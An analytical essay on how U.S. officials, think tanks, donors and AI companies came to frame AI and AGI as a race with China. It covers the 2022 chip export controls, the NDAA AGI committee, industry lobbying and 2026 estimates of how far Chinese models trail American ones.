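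Four of the committee's six duties concern the Pentagon's own preparations. Members must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, and forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. They must also study how such systems would affect military operations and plan safeguards so that people can override them. The other two duties concern adversaries' pursuit of AGI and defenses against it, though the law does not name China. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the committee, so the idea appealed to people who wanted more attention to risk as well as to those worried about rivals.

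Three months later Senator Jim Banks, a member of the China-competition coalition, tried to turn Congress's fairly balanced assignment into a study of China. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he suggested six subjects for the committee, all tied to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted to know which Chinese companies and scientists mattered most, how Chinese leaders thought about AGI, and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese project. He also asked whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one side gained a lasting lead. That question would matter even without China, but Banks asked about the lead and not about whether anyone could control the result.

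In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material as of June 30, 2026, showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so this does not prove neglect. But the law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements.

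The same NDAA required a separate Pentagon team to develop a method for assessing AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year and is no longer in research. A very powerful model that a few dozen people were testing could therefore fall outside the requirement.

### Did these offices push the framing?

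Defense officials helped frame AI as an international rivalry well before ChatGPT. From 2014, Work and other Pentagon leaders promoted a "third offset", a plan to use autonomy and AI to counter the military gains of China and Russia. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions, according to Transformer. These officials argued for the framing in public when Congress had shown only occasional interest, so their offices promoted it as well as benefiting from it.

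There is much less evidence that they did the same for AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official concluded the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". An office looking for a reason to declare an AGI race could have used Altman's claim, but this one did not.

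Eight years later, Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who testified about two races, thought that many people in Washington still did not know AGI could arrive soon, or discounted the possibility. Congress, not the Pentagon, then proposed the AGI committee. The White House was also pressing the security agencies to move faster on AI (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The largest budget request came in April 2026, after both parties had begun talking about a race. The Department of War said it needed its new computing centers to "win the AI arms race", but its description of its AI plans does not mention AGI.

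The best evidence on the other side is a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Basumallik and colleagues. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, so Hegseth had at least considered the safety argument and decided that speed mattered more. But he was a political appointee carrying out a president's policy, and a different president could have chosen a different defense secretary.

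The military also has its own tradition of worrying about control, and officers have good reason to dislike a weapon that doesn't follow orders. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran Maven and then the Joint AI Center, strongly advocated military AI but in 2019 made an exception for the command of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI require that people be able to shut down a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A standing directive requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and since the 2026 NDAA the department must tell Congress when it waives that directive. But these rules apply only to systems the military builds or uses, so they would not restrain a company testing an unreleased model in its own data center.

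Beall went further after leaving government. In a May 2025 speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he argued that treating the two races as one "invites catastrophe" and that the United States probably needed a grand bargain with China, including a treaty on AGI. He raised nationalization as a last resort. But he also called for tighter export controls, missile defense and much faster military use of AI, so he had not left the coalition. He said that many of the people he spoke to in Congress, industry and the last two administrations believed nothing could stop the race. Officials who believe that will probably plan for the race, though they have little reason to promote it.

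Members of Congress would probably have called AGI a race even without these offices, because they could draw on the select committee, the Huawei precedent and the companies' warnings. The offices mattered more for what happened next, because they had contracts, computers and staff with security clearances that a president could use at once. In October 2026 Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, although the agencies he coordinates exist mainly to watch other countries.

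## The view that a small group of officials made the link

The October 2022 controls on advanced chips are the best evidence that particular people shaped how Washington dealt with AI. A few specialists who had written about chips and China outside government joined the Biden administration in 2021, and their proposals became binding rules before the release of ChatGPT. On this view, the executive branch already had a policy of keeping computing power from China when Congress began to discuss AGI, and it had that policy because of the particular people in four or five jobs.

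### A commission and a think tank

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several members came from technology companies. In a final report of about 750 pages, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete in AI. According to Transformer, it asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

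Chris McGuire, on loan from the State Department, directed the commission's research. His team had recognized chips as a chokepoint, he recalled in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which is based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The first Trump administration had already shown that the government had the legal means to use that chokepoint.

Scholars at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny ran, were reaching similar conclusions. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan wrote reports there urging the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips and the machines that make them. By the end of 2021, Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan and McGuire all worked for the Biden administration.

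Schmidt, vice chair Robert Work and staff director Ylli Bajraktari carried on the commission's work at a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project's *Economy Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists them along with Matt Pottinger, an adviser who had worked in Trump's White House. Sullivan chose the project's summit in September 2022 to announce a new goal for export controls.

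### Inside the White House

The fullest account of what happened next is Chivvis (2026), a history of Biden's China policy that relies heavily on interviews with former officials. Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was the most senior of the group and oversaw technology policy for both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. He left to run the think tank RAND in July 2022, before the controls came out. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology, and several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. McGuire worked with him to find the parts of the chip supply chain that China could not easily replace. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI, and he made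 the same case inside the White House.

The group moved quickly at first. Officials had instructions to work on equipment controls before Biden took office. By the summer of 2021 cabinet-level officials had approved an internal strategy paper, and a plan was ready late that year. Then the departments argued for months about how far to go.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought that China would catch up whatever Washington did. They thought that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology would give the United States leverage later, and that a ban would push China to build its own chip industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tended to agree. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted tougher limits. Biden sided with them, though he told his staff to keep the controls narrow.

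Two events in 2022 affected the timing. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. One official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

This dispute comes closer to a critical juncture than anything in the Huawei or TikTok cases. Cabinet members seriously considered a different policy, and a president who trusted Yellen more than Sullivan on this question could have chosen it.

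### What the rule restricted

The rule of October 7, 2022, required a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips, many of the machines that make advanced chips, and some goods for supercomputers. Officials would deny license applications by default. Through the foreign direct product rule, the restrictions also covered chips made abroad.

A chip needed a license only if it met two thresholds. The first was for processing power. The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992. The second threshold was for exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 just reached. Developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, so a fast chip with slow connections is much less useful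 to them. Chhabra described this combination of processing power and connection speed a week before the rule came out, at an event published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022).

The two thresholds left an obvious gap. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell for about a year.

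The policy behind the rule was more ambitious than the thresholds. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in foundational technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the NSCAI, which had asked for a two-generation lead only eighteen months before.

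The technical reason, according to Chivvis, is that a buyer with enough older chips can match the computing power of a smaller number of new ones if it can afford the electricity. Most officials assumed that China could. A fixed lead in chips would therefore not guarantee a lead in AI.

### Was AGI the reason?

None of the public statements from 2022 names AGI as a reason for the controls. Sullivan discussed AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. Chhabra mentioned large language models and weapons development. Officials justified the rule mainly on military grounds, including China's use of American chips to modernize its nuclear forces.

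This silence is weaker evidence than it looks. Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out while interviewing Buchanan in December 2024 that the law requires an agency to state sufficient reasons for using its powers, not every reason it has (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Allen asked whether increasingly general AI models had been on Buchanan's mind in 2022. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues. He said he had believed such models and computing power were important since before he joined the government, but that the military facts were "kind of all you need".

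A year later, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan credited his conviction to OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and to a paper from the same year on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power. Yet he insisted that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". In a March 2025 interview quoted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he had said that Biden's team was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after the team left office.

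Recollections like these deserve some caution. By 2025 Buchanan knew that his prediction about computing power had proved right, which makes it easy to remember having been sure of it. Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls, as he explains in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. But Buchanan had published his argument about computing power before he took office, so he didn't invent it afterwards. A former White House official also told Chivvis that small actions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later.

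The evidence for the stronger claims is weaker. Chivvis writes that Biden officials thought restrictions were essential for winning the race to AGI, but the footnote names a White House summary of Biden's 2022 meeting with Xi Jinping and links to a McKinsey explainer on AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as one half of a strategy for getting the United States to AGI, but this is an analyst's interpretation of the controls' logic. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* mentions a planning exercise that Sullivan organized in 2022, covering "possibly even the arrival of AGI", but the word "possibly" makes this account hard to rely on.

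Transformer reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, and this account fits the documents better. The specialists probably expected AI to become far more powerful, though not necessarily to reach AGI, and wanted China to have less of it. AI's military uses were enough to persuade the rest of the government.

### The updates of 2023 and 2024

Biden's officials planned to revise the controls about once a year. In October 2023 they dropped the test of connection speed, which had allowed exports of the A800 and H800. The new tests were based on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centers. The revised controls covered both chips, along with some powerful gaming chips. They also now applied to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

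Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The White House and the three other departments involved refused. So the advocates of tight controls were still winning arguments inside the administration a year after the first rule.

The Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that chip factories cannot easily do without, agreed in January 2023 to join the American controls, though they never went as far as Washington wanted. In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and the Treasury issued its final rule in October 2024. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and extended its control over chipmaking machines built abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. The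 Biden administration issued a global rule on the spread of AI chips in its last days.

By then the best chips Chinese companies could make were about five years behind the top of the market, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). The policy had also expanded beyond the "small yard, high fence", or strict protection for a short list of technologies, that Sullivan had promised. CNAS (2024) said the contradictions in that idea were "piling up". Raimondo, whose department had written the rules, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

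Buchanan thinks the controls should have been tighter from the start. He would have used the 2023 performance measure in 2022 and restricted memory earlier. He and his interviewer discussed how sales of chipmaking equipment to China had roughly doubled after the first rule, because the restrictions covered some factories but not others nearby. If the small group had been as powerful as its critics suggest, it would presumably have closed these gaps sooner.

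### Why being first might matter

After ChatGPT, a more explicit argument for the controls spread in Washington. It has four steps:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Progress may then speed up suddenly, because AI systems could do the work of AI researchers.
3. The first country to get there may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could catch up or resist.
4. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, so control over chips can decide who gets there first.

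The steps depend on each other. Without a sudden acceleration, a country that is a year behind reaches AGI a year later, which is unpleasant but not decisive. A ban on chip sales also gives China a strong reason to build its own chips. China may not have enough time to do so if AGI arrives in 2028, but by 2045 the ban may have created the independent Chinese chip industry that Yellen's department feared. People who disagree about chip sales to China are therefore often disagreeing about when AGI will come.

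Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being close, and that progress had plateaued. AI's advances in 2026 have made the claim of a plateau outdated, but they don't establish when superintelligence will arrive.

The third step is the most speculative. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed decisive strategic advantage long before ChatGPT, but not in terms of great-power rivalry. The essay calls the advantage hypothetical and warns that believing in it is dangerous. If Beijing thought that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Each side might also consider attacking the other's data centers. Either danger could arise if just one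 government believed in the advantage, even if the advantage were not real.

The argument also assumes that China is trying to get to AGI first. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in an essay for The Wire China that Beijing has not made AGI a national priority and is more interested in spreading AI through its economy. If they are right, the controls might still be useful, but not for winning a race to AGI.

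There is more evidence for the importance of chips. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told Congress in June 2026 that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly named access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Both can be true, since a constraint can slow a country down without stopping it. But a delay matters much more to someone who accepts the first three steps.

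### Open Philanthropy's money

Several of the institutions involved shared a donor, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and tries to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Transformer reports that it funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The foundation had also given $30 million to OpenAI, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

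The Cairo Review presents this money as helping to turn general worries about AI into restrictions on China. Transformer names CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. It discloses that the foundation is its main funder, but its article includes no response from the foundation, the two think tanks or Horizon. Buchanan attributes his views to published research and to what GPT-3 could do, which partly answers the charge.

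The grants show that the foundation supported places where future officials developed their ideas, but not that it told anyone what to conclude. A donor worried about catastrophe from any country's AI also had no obvious reason to want a policy aimed at one country, and would more naturally have favored tests or licenses that covered American laboratories too. The fellows in congressional offices can't have had much to do with the 2022 controls, because Congress did not vote on them.

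The money is a more convincing explanation for why officials chose to control computing power. People concerned about AI safety had been discussing computing power as a way to control AI development since at least 2018, when Jack Clark and others stressed its importance in a report on malicious uses of AI. Donors had helped pay for a proposal that was ready when officials wanted to act, and export controls let the government apply it to China without applying it to American laboratories.

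### What institutions would have done anyway

An institutionalist can accept nearly all of this and still think that which officials were involved mattered little. In November 2018, as War on the Rocks recounts, Trump's Commerce Department proposed export controls on 14 categories of emerging technology, including the whole field of AI. His administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines. In April 2022, six months before the new rule, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) found that Washington was increasingly using technology restrictions and that both parties supported strengthening them at least somewhat.

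A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's team had used laws that already existed and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Congress was also already worried about China when it created the NSCAI, which gave several of these people their platform.

The controls also did not depend on a shared belief about AGI. The Pentagon supported them because it feared that China's military was catching up. According to Chivvis, Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Republicans in Congress wanted the controls to go further. In 2023, Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review that criticized the Commerce Department's export control bureau for too often putting companies' interests ahead of national security. Feith's argument in 2026 was based on China's shortage of computing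 power and did not depend on AGI either.

Some tightening of controls on China's chip industry was very likely under any administration in 2022, but the ban on selling China the best AI chips was less certain. It surprised even people who followed the industry closely, and two cabinet secretaries had doubts about the approach. If Sullivan had filled a few technology posts with people who shared Yellen's view, the government would probably still have restricted some equipment and blacklisted more Chinese companies. But Nvidia might well have kept selling China chips close to its best, as Commerce proposed in 2023. Chinese companies could then have bought H100s in quantity before Congress had heard much about AGI.

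The same change would have made less difference to how people in Washington talked. The rivalry framing was already years old, and the House would still have created its select committee on China. Chhabra and his colleagues created the rivalry's most important policy, but in public they justified it by citing weapons and computing power. Others, including some who ran companies, argued that the contest was over AGI.

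## The view that companies sold the race

Some of the people who told Washington that AGI was a race stood to make money from one. On this view, technology companies and their investors learned that officials would grant many requests from anyone who promised to help beat China. They presented their requests that way until Washington took the race for granted. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes this case. An article by Liu in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on much of the same material. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, has made a similar argument since 2019.

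Liu and the institute both collect what executives and lobbyists said about China and compare it with what they were asking for at the time. This is good evidence of how companies behave but much weaker evidence of what changed officials' minds, because a company can repeat an argument for years to people who already believe it. Most of their examples also involve somebody bringing up China, so they can't show how often companies lobbied without mentioning it, or how often mentioning it failed.

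*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the 2023 and 2024 congressional hearings on AI oversight, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between countries. One speaker warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had drawn the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that Chinese companies faced fewer restrictions.

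### What each company wanted

Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He wanted to avoid a breakup of the company, and a photographer captured his notes, which the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* quotes: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." He also wanted room to develop facial recognition. He accepted special consent for it but asked that companies still be free to innovate, or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*. *US-China AI Race* describes him as objecting to consent requirements, which overstates his answer.

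Sam Altman wanted money. His reported 2017 warning to intelligence officials about China is the earliest pitch in either account that concerned AGI specifically.

In 2021 the big platforms wanted to stop antitrust bills in the House. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills endangered national security, and twelve former security officials signed a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the bills became law, but President Biden had already rejected the argument that July, in an executive order that called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

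Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, he told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

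The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024 was about avoiding regulation. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety before release. Transformer reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI opposed the bill fifteen months after Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". Anthropic first opposed it, then said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the China argument seems to have had little to do with his decision. Eight Democratic members of Congress urged him to reject it, and the passage of their letter quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) is about California's economy. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost,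 regardless of what people used them for.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter export controls. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would build advanced AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining, and use their military superiority to deter those that refused. Amodei credited the idea to a RAND draft. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his beliefs and his company's interests favor the same policy, and the essay doesn't show how much each influenced him.

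When the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy in March 2025, OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by government, and freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. According to Transformer, the company's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that Anthropic and Google had also presented their requests as matters of national security.

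The copyright request best shows how the argument works. OpenAI's dispute was with copyright owners such as writers and publishers, many of them American, and did not involve China. Still, the argument had some merit, because a rule that bound American developers but not Chinese ones could put the Americans at a disadvantage. Almost any regulation of an international industry can have this problem, so companies can reuse the argument very easily.

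By 2025 the companies were also spending on elections. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favored a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta set up two more super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other states. Anthropic funded the opposing side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

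Companies asked the government for more over these years. The AI Now Institute describes an earlier period, when they cited China to keep the government from interfering, and an "AI arms race 2.0", when they also sought investment, subsidies and contracts. It says the second period began under Biden.

### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, because it could help criminals hack into banks or power grids. The White House then drafted an executive order on reviewing the most capable models before release. The draft asked developers to submit models up to 90 days in advance and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns*.

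Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026)).

Trump's stated reason is on the record, but most of the evidence of industry pressure comes from unnamed sources. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cited sources who said that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the signing. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until late March, called Trump that Thursday to raise his concerns, according to press accounts cited in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). PYMNTS noted that Musk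 publicly disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve the order. At least some of the lobbying probably happened, since several outlets reported it. It is less clear that the lobbying gave Trump his reason, because he had been describing regulation as a way to lose to China since his election.

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

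Lobbyists do not appear to have made the order voluntary, because the May draft already was. The clearest change was to the review period, which fell from as many as 90 days to 30. If the lobbying caused this change, the opponents won a shorter review and a delay of less than two weeks, but the order they had reportedly tried to stop was still issued.

The companies also disagreed with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic favored voluntary vetting, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who ran competing AI businesses, reportedly opposed the order. According to Semafor's sources, the opponents succeeded in May because they could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff who already wanted AI to develop faster. The opponents seem to have relied more on these existing allies than on changing officials' minds.

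### Nvidia against Anthropic

The companies' disagreement over chips is a bigger problem for the theory. Anthropic says the United States will win by keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls.

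Commercial interest explains these positions well. Nvidia loses sales when Washington closes the Chinese market, and Anthropic sells no chips. Much of the industry had turned toward exports by 2025, and Phenomenal World similarly argues that this was because American technology businesses had reached the limits of what they could earn behind hardware controls.

But interest doesn't explain why companies with opposite aims all talked about China. They most likely did so because their audience already cared about it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything could get it done. If so, the companies were responding to a demand at least as much as creating one. The AI Now Institute's own account of 2023 fits this reading. The companies said they favored regulation that year, when lawmakers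 were worried about safety, and many dropped the position once the political mood changed.

Some of the people shaping AI policy had also worked in the technology industry or invested in it. Sacks invested in AI companies before and during his rise in Trump's circle. Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's technology advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had chaired the NSCAI. They did not need to lobby from outside, so their influence counts as evidence both for the view that companies sold the framing and for the view that a few officials chose it.

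### When the argument failed

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters said differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements that year about protecting the country's lead.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed the night before. Still, supporters could not get it through a Republican Senate, even with a president who favored their aim, a must-pass bill and the China argument.

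Their opponents wanted to protect particular state laws. Blackburn's state had a law against imitating musicians' voices without permission. Governors and attorneys general, including many Republicans, did not want Washington to cancel laws on child safety and fraud. The China argument had worked better against bills like SB 1047, which would have created a new restriction, than it did against existing laws. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance and discourages states from regulating AI. An administration needs far fewer votes than Congress to pursue limits on state regulation, but it cannot cancel a state's law by publishing a plan.

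### When companies asked to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly supported a coordinated AI slowdown on safety grounds. Trump refused, citing competition with China, and he and his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also turned down appeals to work with Beijing (The Star, October 2, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Meanwhile, the White House had been considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

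If the race had depended on the companies' continued promotion, their call for a slowdown should have weakened it. Perhaps it never depended on them. Or perhaps they had promoted it so successfully that they could no longer reverse it, as Baumgartner and Jones's theory of self-reinforcing change would predict.

The first possibility is more convincing for AI in general. Transformer itself describes technology companies using a fear already raised by China's 2017 plan.

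The companies probably had much more influence on the idea of a race to AGI. In 2017 few people in Washington thought about AGI, and the companies trying to build it were the main source of claims about when it would arrive and how much it would matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story that China is in a race to superintelligence. That phrase covers officials and think tanks as well as companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. A company in such a race has an obvious reason to present its own lead as the nation's. If the companies had kept quiet, Congress would very likely still have treated AI as a contest with China, but it might have taken years longer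 to decide that AGI was the goal.

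## The view that the rivalry is real and Washington read it correctly

The simplest explanation for why Washington listened to companies' warnings about China is that the warnings were true. The United States and China are the two strongest powers in the world, each prepares for a possible war with the other, and AI is useful to both militaries. Any American government would therefore worry about China's AI, whoever ran its committees or lobbied its legislators. On this view, Washington's focus on China needs no further explanation.

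This view follows the logic of realism, a long-established theory of international relations. Realism holds that states have to look after themselves because no higher authority protects them from each other. A government cannot be sure what a rival intends, so it plans around what the rival could do. Even a modest chance that China would use superior AI to coerce its neighbors or disable American defenses therefore justifies expensive precautions, because failing to prepare could mean losing a war, which is worse than wasting money on a contest that never comes.

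### Those who hold the view

Randall Schriver, chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in the commission's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026) that AI competition with China "carries real stakes for our security and our economy." John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, were blunter in a joint report that November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the spread of cheap Chinese AI models to that of Huawei's equipment and wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap" with America.

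In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND agree that the United States and China are competing over AI, but they describe five races rather than one. The two countries are competing to invent the most advanced AI (including AGI), to use AI in their security services, to spread it through their economies, and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in the race for AGI but is in a much weaker position in the others, and that being first to AGI may not prove decisive.

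There is good evidence that China wants AI for military purposes. The USCC's 2024 report found that China expects AI to play a central role in its military strategy and to help it exploit weaknesses in American forces, according to The Decoder's summary. Kahl and Mitre add that civil-military fusion, Beijing's policy of making commercial technology available to its armed forces, helps China turn new AI into military capability quickly. None of this requires AGI, so a government could reasonably fear Chinese drones and cyberattacks while believing that AGI was decades away.

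### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse on the center's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, so there is some reason to doubt published scores. By August Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared level on benchmarks with American models released one to seven weeks earlier. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, argues that those results overstate how close it was.

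The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI grouped the models by whether their weights were open, not by country, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Moolenaar and Garbarino concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. A five-month gap is hardly different from a six-month one, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so the danger came as much from a powerful model being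 freely available as from China catching up.

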